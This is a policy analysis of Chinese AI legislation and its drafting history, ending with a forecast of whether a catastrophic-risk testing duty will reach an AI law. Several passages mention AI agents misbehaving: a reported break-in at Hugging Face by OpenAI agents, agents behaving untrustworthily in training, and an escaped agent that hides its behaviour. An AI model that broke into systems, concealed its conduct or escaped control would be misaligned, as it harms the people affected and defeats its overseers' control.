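The Carnegie Endowment describes the pushback against the draft as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published specific changes they wanted. Large companies lobbied more quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. According to Sun and Zeng, comments from SenseTime, Megvii, Xiaomi and research institutes linked to the industry ministry also appear to have influenced the text.

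The timing favoured the critics, because ChatGPT had made Chinese AI seem behind, growth was weak and youth unemployment was very high. The final version of the rules gained three articles that encourage innovation, new applications and shared computing resources. It also had six new signatories, several of them responsible for promoting industry or science.

The requirement that all training data be true was also easy to criticize, because most of the data comes from the internet and no developer could ensure that all of it was true. A duty to run a defined test and report the result would have been easier to defend, because a company can always comply with it, even if the result is bad. The 2023 episode is therefore better evidence that drafters will drop impossible standards than that they will drop any burdensome safety duty.

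### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

A clause on AI safety can enter a bill after its first reading, as one did in the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. The Party's cyberspace office consulted the public on the amendments in September 2022 and again in spring 2025, and the Standing Committee held the first reading in September 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the first-reading draft contained nothing on AI.

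Some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public then asked the legislature to respond to AI's rapid development. The Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the bill on 28 September, with cyberspace officials present, and again on 15 October. The legislature's spokesman disclosed the new article on 23 October, and the law passed on 28 October without formal public consultation on the article's wording.

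The wording changed slightly in those last days. The committee proposed that the state strengthen the monitoring and assessment of safety risks and "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The adopted Article 20, which People's Daily's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) quotes in Chinese, merges these two tasks into one phrase and omits the call to innovate in supervision. It also adds AI's "application" to what the state promotes.

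The article remained a statement of principle after these edits, and the spokesman called it that, according to CCTV News. It lists support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power before ethics and risk. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) emphasizes that support in its headline, and CSET also describes the new AI language as mainly about state support.

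The same amendment raised fines for breaches of other articles. A company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan if its neglect of basic cybersecurity duties causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. None of the penalty articles refers to Article 20. If an AI agent disrupted a power grid, its developer might be liable for poor network security, but not for failing to test the agent.

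Article 20 could still help a ministry that wants to regulate. The lawyer Zhang Yanlai told Caixin that it provides a legal foundation for future AI safety rules. That foundation is weak because the article names no department and does not require anyone to write a rule.

Caixin interpreted the amendment as part of a shift away from a single AI law. That was reasonable in October 2025, after the State Council had dropped the draft law from its list, but officials have since promised faster work on comprehensive legislation. The amendment mainly shows how quickly drafters can add a clause on AI safety. They did so within about six weeks of the first reading, though the clause imposed no obligation on any company.

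### AI companions

Drafters both softened and tightened the measures on human-like AI companions, which have been in force since July 2026. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and the final version on 10 April 2026.

The draft covered all "human-like" AI. The final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it explicitly excludes tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants, according to AI Safety in China. The drafters also changed the title of the second chapter from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation".

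The most relevant change is that the final version drops the draft's requirement for a person to take over from the chatbot in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. It instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected the drafters to remove requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale, and a service with millions of users would need a large trained staff to take over these conversations.

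"Takeover" here meant a staff member joining a conversation, not an engineer stopping a model that resists shutdown. The cost argument is also much weaker for frontier testing. A handful of developers would each test a few models a year, so the work would not grow with the number of users.

The final version strengthened protections for children. It requires separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for users under 14. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, as well as content that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. Banning a whole type of service is more intrusive than most of the duties that drafters removed elsewhere, so they are clearly willing to place significant burdens on industry.

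They did so for victims whom the public can easily picture and whose parents can complain to a regulator. AI has not yet helped to cause a pandemic, so a clause against that risk would have no comparable group to support it.

According to Merits & Tree's summary, under the measures companies also cannot reduce their own responsibility by pointing to a machine's autonomous behaviour. If legislators applied this idea to frontier AI, a developer could not excuse an attack by saying its agent had acted on its own.

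### Ethics review and labels

The industry ministry's measures on AI ethics review are the clearest example of a general duty becoming firmer. The August 2025 draft required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit". The final version of April 2026 dropped that qualification, according to AI Safety in China. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. An ethics service centre may carry out the first or second review of a project, but not both.

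Unlike the 2023 measures, these rules cover the research stage. A committee could refuse to approve a project that might produce a dangerous model, but it would need expertise in biology or hacking to recognise the danger. CAICT and another institute plan to write standards for assessing ethical risk, which will largely determine whether committees look for dangerous capabilities.

Regulators moved faster on AI-generated content. In March 2025, according to CAICT, the CAC and three other agencies issued measures that require companies to label it, together with a mandatory national standard that explains how. Labels are much easier to specify than tests for loss of control, since an inspector can see whether one is there. Other adopted rules have similarly concrete subjects. A March 2025 rule on facial recognition, for example, bars companies from making it the only way to verify identity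 if another method would work.

### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars could be the first AI systems covered by detailed duties in a national law. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee first reviewed in August 2026, includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The 2021 ministry draft had only one new provision on such vehicles, covering their testing and marketing.

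Xinhua does not describe the chapter's clauses. They could range from permission to test cars on public roads to duties on manufacturers backed by fines. The bill has had only one reading. The main change to watch for in the next draft is a weakening or strengthening of any duties on manufacturers.

Even a strong chapter on automated driving would be limited evidence about frontier AI, because regulators of frontier models lack two advantages that road regulators have. Road regulators already approve vehicles, license drivers and investigate crashes, so drafters can extend a working system to automated driving. Crashes are also frequent enough to show whether a rule works.

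### The emergency law and the national emergency plan

The Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026. Xinhua reported that the same decision also amended 14 other laws but gave no details of the changes, so it is not yet known whether the amendment mentions AI. Judging only from its format, a decision that covers so many laws is more likely to make technical corrections than to create a new regime for AI.

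An AI clause in this law would be important, because scholars have already proposed building frontier safety policies on the emergency system.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside hazards such as earthquakes and infectious diseases. A later State Council white paper on national security called for "rapid, effective response" in emerging technologies such as AI, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues.

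The plan is a policy document that tells officials what to prepare for, and it does not oblige AI developers to do anything. Officials can watch for earthquakes with their own instruments and for epidemics through hospital reports, but most early signs of a dangerous AI model would appear inside the company that built it. Officials would see them only if developers had to report worrying test results, and none of the rules above clearly requires that. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues similarly find that existing rules deal mainly with content and security harms, although they think regulators could extend the assessment and monitoring duties in those rules to catastrophic risk.

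### Local regulations

Local legislatures are writing AI rules faster than the national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. By mid-October 2026, at least eight more provinces and cities were drafting their own, according to the news magazine Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), and Guangzhou's draft was close to its third reading. All of these regulations and drafts are meant to promote the AI industry or AI development, but the new drafts contain more specific safety duties than the 2022 regulations.

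| Place | Stage in October 2026 | Main safety provisions in press and law-firm summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen and Shanghai | Adopted in 2022 | Assessment and risk warnings before high-risk uses; disclosure and later checks for other uses |
| Jiangsu | In first review | Content checks and emergency response by generative AI providers; explanations of decisions that affect people's rights |
| Wuxi | In first review | Content checks and emergency response |
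| Nanjing | In first review | Limited trials for new technology with uncertain risks; monitoring of job losses |
| Xiamen | In first review | A chapter on safety governance |
| Hangzhou | Awaiting first review | Content checks; assessment of algorithms for fairness and explainability; limited trials; risk assessment and emergency response |

Liaowang and Merits & Tree describe no provision that imposes a duty aimed at extreme risk. Hangzhou's system for assessing AI risks and responding to emergencies comes closest. Officials could use it to examine a model for dangerous capabilities, but the summaries mention no such purpose. The full drafts are long, and one could contain a broader clause that the summaries leave out.

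The Liaowang article says that recent cases of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training make it more urgent to keep AI explainable and under human control. As an example of a response, it cites a clause in Jiangsu's draft that would let people ask for an understandable explanation when an algorithm makes a decision about them in areas such as health care, finance or the courts. That right is useful for a patient or borrower, but it would not help an engineer detect or stop an agent that was hiding its behaviour.

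Local drafters could choose to grade systems by capability. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told Liaowang that the level of supervision should depend on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and what a prior risk assessment finds. But the drafts mainly grade risk by use, which works poorly for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

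Cities also have a reason to avoid strict rules for frontier developers. They compete for AI companies, and a developer could move its headquarters to escape an expensive testing requirement that applied in only one city. The experts and local officials Liaowang interviewed thought the national legislature should settle liability, citizens' rights and matters that cross regional borders. Catastrophic risk is one of these cross-border matters, since an attack using a model from Hangzhou could happen anywhere.

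### The Supreme People's Court on liability and open source

The Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on 7 September 2026 to guide judges in AI disputes while China has no AI law. The opinion deals mainly with copyright, faked faces and voices, personal information and self-driving cars, according to Beijing News's commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026).

Its main principle is that liability should match a party's ability to control the risk and its duty of care. A provider cannot foresee everything users will ask a model, so judges should not expect it to block every infringing answer in advance. But the provider must take the necessary measures once a rights holder notifies it.

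This principle works well for a fake image that a company can delete, but it is much less useful once a model has helped someone make a pathogen. It is also ambiguous for loss of control. A developer could argue that it had no control over an escaped agent, while a victim could reply that the developer had full control before switching the agent on. The opinion would be much stricter for frontier developers if judges assessed control at that earlier point.

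The court also protects some open-source developers. Judges may find them not liable for harm if they provide code modules free of charge and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. The aim is to protect volunteers and small teams. The commentary refers to "code modules" in disputes over open-source software, so it is not clear that the protection extends to the weights of a large model. If it did, a company could publish a highly capable model, disclose that it might help with cyberattacks, and have a good defence against claims from victims of such an attack, even if it had done nothing to prevent one.

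Another rule could help those victims. If a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what it shows. A developer that tested a model for dangerous capabilities and hid the results would therefore risk losing on that point. But the rule could also give developers an incentive not to test at all, since a company with no results has nothing to hand over. A legal duty to test would remove that incentive.

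### What this record can and cannot show

Only four of the instruments have two official versions that can be compared directly: the generative AI measures, the companion measures, the ethics review measures and Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. The central duty survived in all three sets of ministry measures, although drafters narrowed or softened it in two. This is modest evidence that a safety duty can survive consultation once it is in a published draft.

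No published official draft contained a duty to test for catastrophic risk, so the sample cannot show how drafters would treat one. Ministries may never have proposed such a duty, or they may have removed it before publication, and the public record would look the same either way. The malware example is too minor to show how drafters would treat such a duty, since it was one item in a list and the wider duty survived.

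The pattern also may not carry over to an AI law. Three of the four comparisons involve departmental rules, which one ministry usually leads. More ministries would bargain over a law, but a law could also impose penalties that make a duty worth fighting for. The largest cuts date from 2023, when Chinese leaders worried about falling behind and officials rarely spoke about loss of control. By September 2026, the CAC was publicly warning about loss of control.

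The table rates each instrument's strongest safety provision on the four-strength scale, whatever harm it addresses. "At least 3" means companies have a binding duty, with or without a penalty for breaching it. None of the provisions described above explicitly targets a catastrophic hazard.

| Instrument | Legal rank | Harm addressed | Strength | Change from draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
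| Generative AI measures (2023) | Departmental rule | Forbidden content, discrimination, breaches of privacy | 4, with weak penalties | Softened; research exempted and fines removed |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025) | Law | AI risks in general | 1 | Added after the first reading, then shortened slightly |
| Companion measures (2026) | Departmental rule | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to minors | At least 3 | Softened in general, tightened for children |
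| Ethics review measures (2026) | Departmental rule | Ethical risks in research and development | At least 3 | Tightened slightly |
| Road Traffic Safety Law revision (2026) | Draft law | Accidents involving automated vehicles | Not yet clear | Grew from a provision in 2021 to a chapter; no final text |
| Emergency Response Law amendment (2026) | Law | Emergencies of all kinds | Not established for AI | Not established |
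| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Policy document | Emergencies, including AI security incidents | No duty on developers | Not established |
| Local AI regulations (2022–2026) | Local regulations, mostly drafts | Illegal content, opaque algorithms, job losses | Up to at least 3 | Most have no final text |
| Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | Guidance for courts | Infringement, privacy, damage to reputation | Affects liability after harm | Not established |

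## Forecasting whether a catastrophic-risk provision reaches the statute

A catastrophic-risk provision will become part of an AI law only if the legislature passes the law, the government's draft contains the provision, and the provision survives the State Council's review and the legislature's readings. Multiplying the chances of these three conditions gives the provision's chance of enactment, as long as each estimate assumes that the conditions listed before it have been met.

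Whether a catastrophic-risk provision reaches the statute depends heavily on the kind of provision. At the weakest of the four levels, a statement of principle would only have to name a catastrophic hazard, such as loss of human control. At the strongest, developers would have a duty to test frontier models for such hazards before release, with a penalty if they didn't. That duty counts as lost here if drafters remove the penalty, the named hazards or the requirement to test before release, even if a weaker version passes.

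### The inputs and the result

Every percentage in this table is an assumption. The ranges show how far someone could reasonably disagree after looking at the same plans, ministries and earlier rules.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI law passes by March 2028 | 10% | 4–25% | AI is still a preparatory project, with no public draft |
| An AI law passes by the end of 2030 | 50% | 30–70% | Officials keep promising one, but have missed earlier hopes |
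| The draft has a principle naming a catastrophic hazard | 60% | 40–80% | The CAC and TC260 name loss of control; the main Party texts do not |
| The draft has a penalty-backed testing duty | 25% | 10–50% | Scholars have proposed similar duties; no ministry has |
| The principle survives | 85% | 75–95% | It costs companies and ministries almost nothing |
| The testing duty survives intact | 40% | 20–60% | Drafters of earlier AI rules kept central duties but often narrowed them |

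The first date is the end of the current legislature's term, and the second is the end of the Five-Year Plan. The Standing Committee held six sessions in 2025, according to Changhao's *Year in Review*. At that pace it has about eight left in this term, and an AI bill would normally need three of them.

By the end of 2030, the central values give:

- Statement of principle: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.255, or about 26 per cent.
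- Testing duty with penalties: 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

The principle has about a 5 per cent chance of being in an enacted AI law by March 2028, and the testing duty has about a 1 per cent chance. If an AI law passes, those chances rise to roughly 50 per cent and 10 per cent.

The next table shows the effect of moving one input at a time from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their central values.

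| Input changed | Principle by end of 2030 | Testing duty by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a law passes | 15.3–35.7% | 3.0–7.0% |
| Whether the draft contains the provision | 17.0–34.0% | 2.0–10.0% |
| Whether the provision survives | 22.5–28.5% | 2.5–7.5% |

Whether the principle reaches the statute depends mostly on whether a law passes, but the biggest unknown for the testing duty is whether a ministry writes it into the draft. Before March 2028, both provisions depend mostly on passage, because there are so few ways for a law to reach a vote by then.

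The formula leaves out late additions. Legislators added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law after the first reading, and they could do the same with a principle here. If they added one in a quarter of the cases where the draft lacked it, the chance of a principle reaching the statute by 2030 would rise from 26 to about 31 per cent. A testing duty is much harder to add late, since it would reopen the bargaining over who enforces it.

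The inputs also tend to move together. Suppose a Chinese frontier model contributed to a serious attack inside China. The chances might then be 70 per cent for a law by 2030, 60 per cent for a testing duty in the draft and 65 per cent for that duty surviving into the statute, which multiply to 27 per cent. If such an incident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, it would account for more than half of the 5 per cent forecast for a strong clause.

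### The Biosecurity Law

China passed its Biosecurity Law during the COVID-19 pandemic, but legislators had started work on it before the pandemic began. According to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the law was in Category III of the NPC's five-year plan, the tier for further study, and later in Category I of a special plan on public health. The Standing Committee also included it in the annual plan for 2019. The NPC's environmental protection committee drafted and submitted the bill.

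| Stage | Biosecurity Law | Financial Stability Law |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | October 2019 | December 2022 |
| Second reading | April 2020 | June 2024 |
| Third reading | October 2020 | None reported by early December 2026 |
| Adoption | 17 October 2020 | Still pending |

The Biosecurity Law took 12 months from first reading to adoption, slightly longer than the average of about ten. The pandemic raised the bill's priority and probably kept it from stalling, but the readings were not unusually quick. An AI incident today would have less effect on legislation because there is no AI bill to push forward. But the Biosecurity Law had risen from the lowest tier of the five-year plan to a first reading before the pandemic began, so a bill placed low in a plan can still advance.

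Some of the adopted clauses are strong. In China Daily's translation, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 61 bans developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, and bans helping anyone else develop or obtain them "in any way". Article 35 makes organisations responsible for the safety of their own biotechnology research and requires them to take measures against biosecurity risks. The official text published by the NPC Standing Committee also has a chapter on legal liability.

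It is less clear how much these clauses changed between drafts. According to Xinhua's *Lawmakers review draft biosecurity law* (2020), the third draft required provinces to set up coordination mechanisms and clarified who should release biosecurity information. These changes are administrative, so they give little indication of whether anyone tried to soften the bans.

A ban on biological weapons is also easier to pass than a testing duty, since no legitimate company loses money by obeying it. Article 35 is the better precedent because it puts a duty on researchers before any harm occurs, and legislators accepted it in a field that China also wanted to develop.

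The law may even apply to AI directly. Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to control the listed items. Officials could conceivably list certain AI models or biological design tools, which would cover one catastrophic hazard without an AI law, though there is no public sign that they plan to.

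### The Financial Stability Law

The Financial Stability Law had its first reading in December 2022, but the second draft did not come out until June 2024, 18 months later. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's forthcoming Financial Stability Law* attributes the delay to the reorganisation of early 2023, when the Party created a Central Financial Commission to replace a State Council committee. After the second draft, market participants expected a third reading and a final law by the end of 2024.

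By April 2026 some observers thought the legislature might shelve the financial stability bill, because drafters had moved parts of it into a new, broader Financial Law. A spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission then said that both laws would go ahead, according to Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026). In *NPC Calendar June 2026* (2026), NPC Observer expected the Standing Committee to review the stability bill that month. The bill was not among the laws adopted in November, almost four years after its first reading.

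A new AI commission, or a dispute over a new regulator, could delay an AI bill in the same way. A bill between readings would be especially vulnerable to delay if the Party reorganises the government again around the handover in March 2028.

The second draft allowed regulators to take over a failing financial institution or revoke its licence. They could fine institutions up to 10 million yuan, or up to ten times their illegal gains if those exceeded 1 million yuan, and ban responsible individuals from the industry for life. The draft also set up a stability fund, paid for mainly by the industry.

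The fund has reappeared in the March 2026 consultation draft of the Financial Law. Financial institutions would have to pay into it, and a central coordinating body would manage its use, according to GMT8 Press' *Draft Financial Law* (2026). The stability bill's second draft kept the takeover powers and lifetime bans, but they have no legal force without a final law. A strong clause can outlast a stalled bill by moving to another one, as the fund did, so supporters of frontier testing might do better with a second bill in mind, such as another amendment to the Cybersecurity Law.

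The Financial Law is the more encouraging comparison for timing. Its drafters consulted the public in March 2026, and it had its first reading on 23 June. It may also be a model for the AI law's structure. Xinhua described the Financial Law as a "foundational, comprehensive" law that guides the whole field. It is the "1" in what Xinhua called a "1+N+X" system, where N stands for laws on banking, insurance and securities, and X for other laws and regulations. Caixin reported that the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng used the same two adjectives for the AI law in November and promised narrower legislation alongside it.

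If drafters copied that structure, a principle about catastrophic risk would fit in the general law, while the testing duty could end up in a narrower law, perhaps years later. But a general law can still be strong. The Financial Law draft has 95 articles, heavier penalties and a backstop to ensure that no financial activity goes unsupervised. A similar backstop in an AI law would address the risk that every ministry leaves frontier models to another.

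### Competition with the United States

The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in Chinese AI policy in which leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten control when they feel strong. They made the strict algorithm rules of 2022 in a confident period and softened the generative AI measures in an anxious one. Carnegie wrote in 2025 that the cycle had become hard to read because China's models looked strong while its economy looked weak.

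China's position in AI relative to the United States is no easier to judge in 2026. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and that within a day it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for front-end coding. But *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that two months earlier Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had told investors that China had only 5 per cent of American computing power and was two years behind. An official who accepted Liang's assessment would be reluctant to let a test delay a release.

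Competition has also led Chinese officials to consider controls. They met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for frontier models, including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The talks came weeks after the United States had blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The officials also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

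An export licence and a safety test have different purposes. A model that helps with cyberattacks could be banned from export but remain on sale at home. But officials who license exports have to decide which models count as frontier models and find people who can examine them, and a testing duty would require both. On balance, competition makes a strict testing duty less likely to survive, but the export controls it has prompted could make one easier to write.

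### Open weights

A test that could stop the release of a model's weights would restrict open release, a strategy that serves China well. Cheung and Wang explain that open models let developers around the world improve Chinese software, which partly makes up for the shortage of chips. Domestic chipmakers can tune their products to these models. Government, financial and military users can run them offline on classified data, without depending on a foreign supplier. In July Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

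Some in the industry also doubt that open release is very dangerous. A senior engineer at the developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the one country with enough already has better models. That argument is reassuring about a rival state but much less so about a small group of attackers, who might need only a few hours on rented machines or a smaller model derived from the large one.

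Chinese scholars have begun to propose limits on open-source AI. In May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology affecting national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li would go further and bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

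Huang's proposal is the most specific catastrophic-risk clause in the recent Chinese debate because it names the hazards and attaches a consequence. It received academic funding from a major national programme, but this falls short of official backing. Cheung and Wang think the tiered approach is gaining support but have not found it in any legislation so far. If drafters adopted the approach, they would most likely require a security assessment for the top tier of open models. Whether that requirement amounted to a catastrophic-risk provision would again depend on what *anquan* covered.

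### Complaints about compliance

Unlike the 2023 draft on generative AI, a frontier test would affect few companies and would not require anything impossible. Those companies would probably object mainly to delay. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has said that openness brings the company fame, which brings paying customers, and that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's closed service. A developer with that business plan is worse off each week a release waits for a regulator.

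The complaint also has support in the legislature. Nick Chan, an NPC deputy and Hong Kong lawyer who supports AI legislation, said in March that court cases had shown that AI development should not be overly restricted, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). Chan was talking about generative AI in general, but company lobbyists could apply his remark to almost any duty.

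Carnegie notes that leading AI developers may become more hesitant to depart from the Party's implicit preferences as it pays more attention to them. Companies would therefore offer little open resistance to a clause that the leadership clearly wanted. They would lobby over thresholds, deadlines and fines, which separate the strong version of the duty from the weak one.

### Incidents abroad

Foreign incidents in 2026 made loss of control a normal subject for Chinese officials. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) considered the break-in alongside the launch of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The CAC's warning in September referred to incidents of this kind.

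Anthropic's model Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, had a similar effect. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of the rapid advances that have made AI risk a global issue. The think tank warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

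In 钟's October article for Procuratorate Daily, which took OpenAI's slowdown as its starting point, experts repeatedly raised the "Collingridge dilemma": a technology is easy to regulate early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, but very costly to regulate once they are clear. The article concluded that China should move from dealing with problems afterwards to setting rules in advance. Xiong Xiaobiao of Sun Yat-sen University wanted risk assessment and technical protection before harm occurs. Both arguments support testing before release, although Xiong also warned that too much regulation could suppress innovation.

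So far officials have mostly used the incidents to call for international cooperation, better standards and stronger cyber defence. Because the agents were foreign, officials can present the problem as one that American companies caused and Chinese technology can help to solve, without asking whether a Chinese laboratory would have prevented it. The incidents have probably raised the chance that a draft names loss of control. They have done less to raise the chance that it includes the testing duty, and a comparable incident at a Chinese company would do far more.

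### Diplomacy

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since 2024. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", while China's announcement contained no details. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI together.

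An agreement about non-state actors would give Chinese drafters a reason to regulate the misuse of frontier models at home. One obstacle is that anyone can download the models China publishes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined. A testing duty that looked like an American demand could lose support for that reason alone.

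American observers are sceptical too. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the difficulty more to institutions than to intentions. Leaders can endorse a dialogue, but little follows unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and coordinate economic and security interests. This criticism seems more useful for forecasting Chinese law, because a statute could fix the problem. If the talks became technical, China would need a body with the authority to test models, and an AI law is one way to create it.

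The World AI Cooperation Organization probably matters less than its name suggests. Twenty-nine countries signed on as founding members in July, and the Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November. According to Cheung and Wang, the organisation's main offer to developing countries is access to models, which gives China another reason to keep releasing them openly. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects cheap open models with China's bid to set international rules. China might find it awkward to host such an organisation without an AI law of its own, which slightly raises the chance of a general law. Public accounts of the agreement mention no requirement for members to test frontier models.

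### The case for survival and the case for dilution

The best argument that a real duty will survive rests on the Party's interests. A commentary in Lawfare predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually restrict very capable open models because people will use them for hacking, and some of that hacking will embarrass the Party. Officials would only have to dislike political risk, a motive they have acted on quickly before, and wouldn't need to worry about humanity's future or trust the United States. Huang Li's proposal shows what the clause could look like, and Chen Bing's shows how to confine it to a few models. A narrow test with a clear consequence would not affect most companies in the industry.

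Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission made the best case for dilution in the 2024 speech, which called for narrow rules first and described failure to develop as the greatest lack of security. Carnegie notes that Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholar drafts, used almost the same phrase as the title of an analysis of the generative AI rules. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University now argues for achieving most of the aims of AI legislation by repeatedly revising existing laws as problems appear. On this view, a general law should contain what everyone can agree on, so a disputed test with heavy fines is a poor candidate. The drafters could put a sentence about frontier safety in the general provisions and leave the rest to standards, without rejecting frontier safety itself.

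The case for dilution is stronger for an AI law passed in the next few years, because it is based on how officials already work, while the case for survival depends on an embarrassment that hasn't happened yet. But the Lawfare argument may well be right about regulation in general. Regulators who wanted to restrict a dangerous model quickly could use export controls, the CAC's filing system or a State Council regulation, and any of these might come before the law.

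### Signs that should change the forecast

Several public events over the next year or so would replace some of these assumptions with evidence. The percentages in this table are also assumptions.

| Sign | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The Standing Committee's 2027 plan lists an AI law for first review | Chance of passage by March 2028 rises from 10% to about 35% |
| The 2027 plan leaves AI in the preparatory tier | Chance of passage by March 2028 falls to about 3% |
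| The State Council's 2027 plan names a drafter | Passage becomes more likely; a CAC lead probably favours an enforceable duty more than an NDRC lead |
| The NPC education and science committee reports a complete draft | Passage by 2030 rises to perhaps 60% |
| A ministry publishes a draft for comment | The text largely settles whether the draft contains each provision |
| The State Council approves a bill | A first reading is likely within about three months |
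| The first-reading text contains the full testing duty | Its chance of survival rises from 40% to about 60%, because it has passed the ministries |
| TC260 issues a national standard that tests for help with weapons | Chance of a testing duty in the draft rises from 25% to about 35% |
| The State Council issues its own regulation on frontier models | The law is less likely to contain the duty, though the regulation may achieve the same aim |
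| A Chinese model contributes to a serious incident in China | The incident scenario, with its 27% for the testing duty, becomes the better guide |

The first two rows are consistent with the 10 per cent estimate if AI has slightly better than a one-in-five chance of moving up to first review in 2027. If that chance is much higher, the estimate for March 2028 should be higher too.

State Council approval is a useful sign because it comes late and is public. The central bank revision reached the Standing Committee about a month after approval. The revision of the banking supervision law took about three months, according to Caixin's *China Lawmakers Review Banking Law to Rein In Financial Risks* (2025).

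Officials have been promising to "accelerate" legislation since March, so more such promises should hardly change the forecast. A speech would be stronger evidence if it named both a hazard and an obligation, such as a requirement that developers test models for help with biological weapons before release. In a published draft, the parts to check are the articles on assessments and penalties and the list of exemptions, especially any for open-source models.
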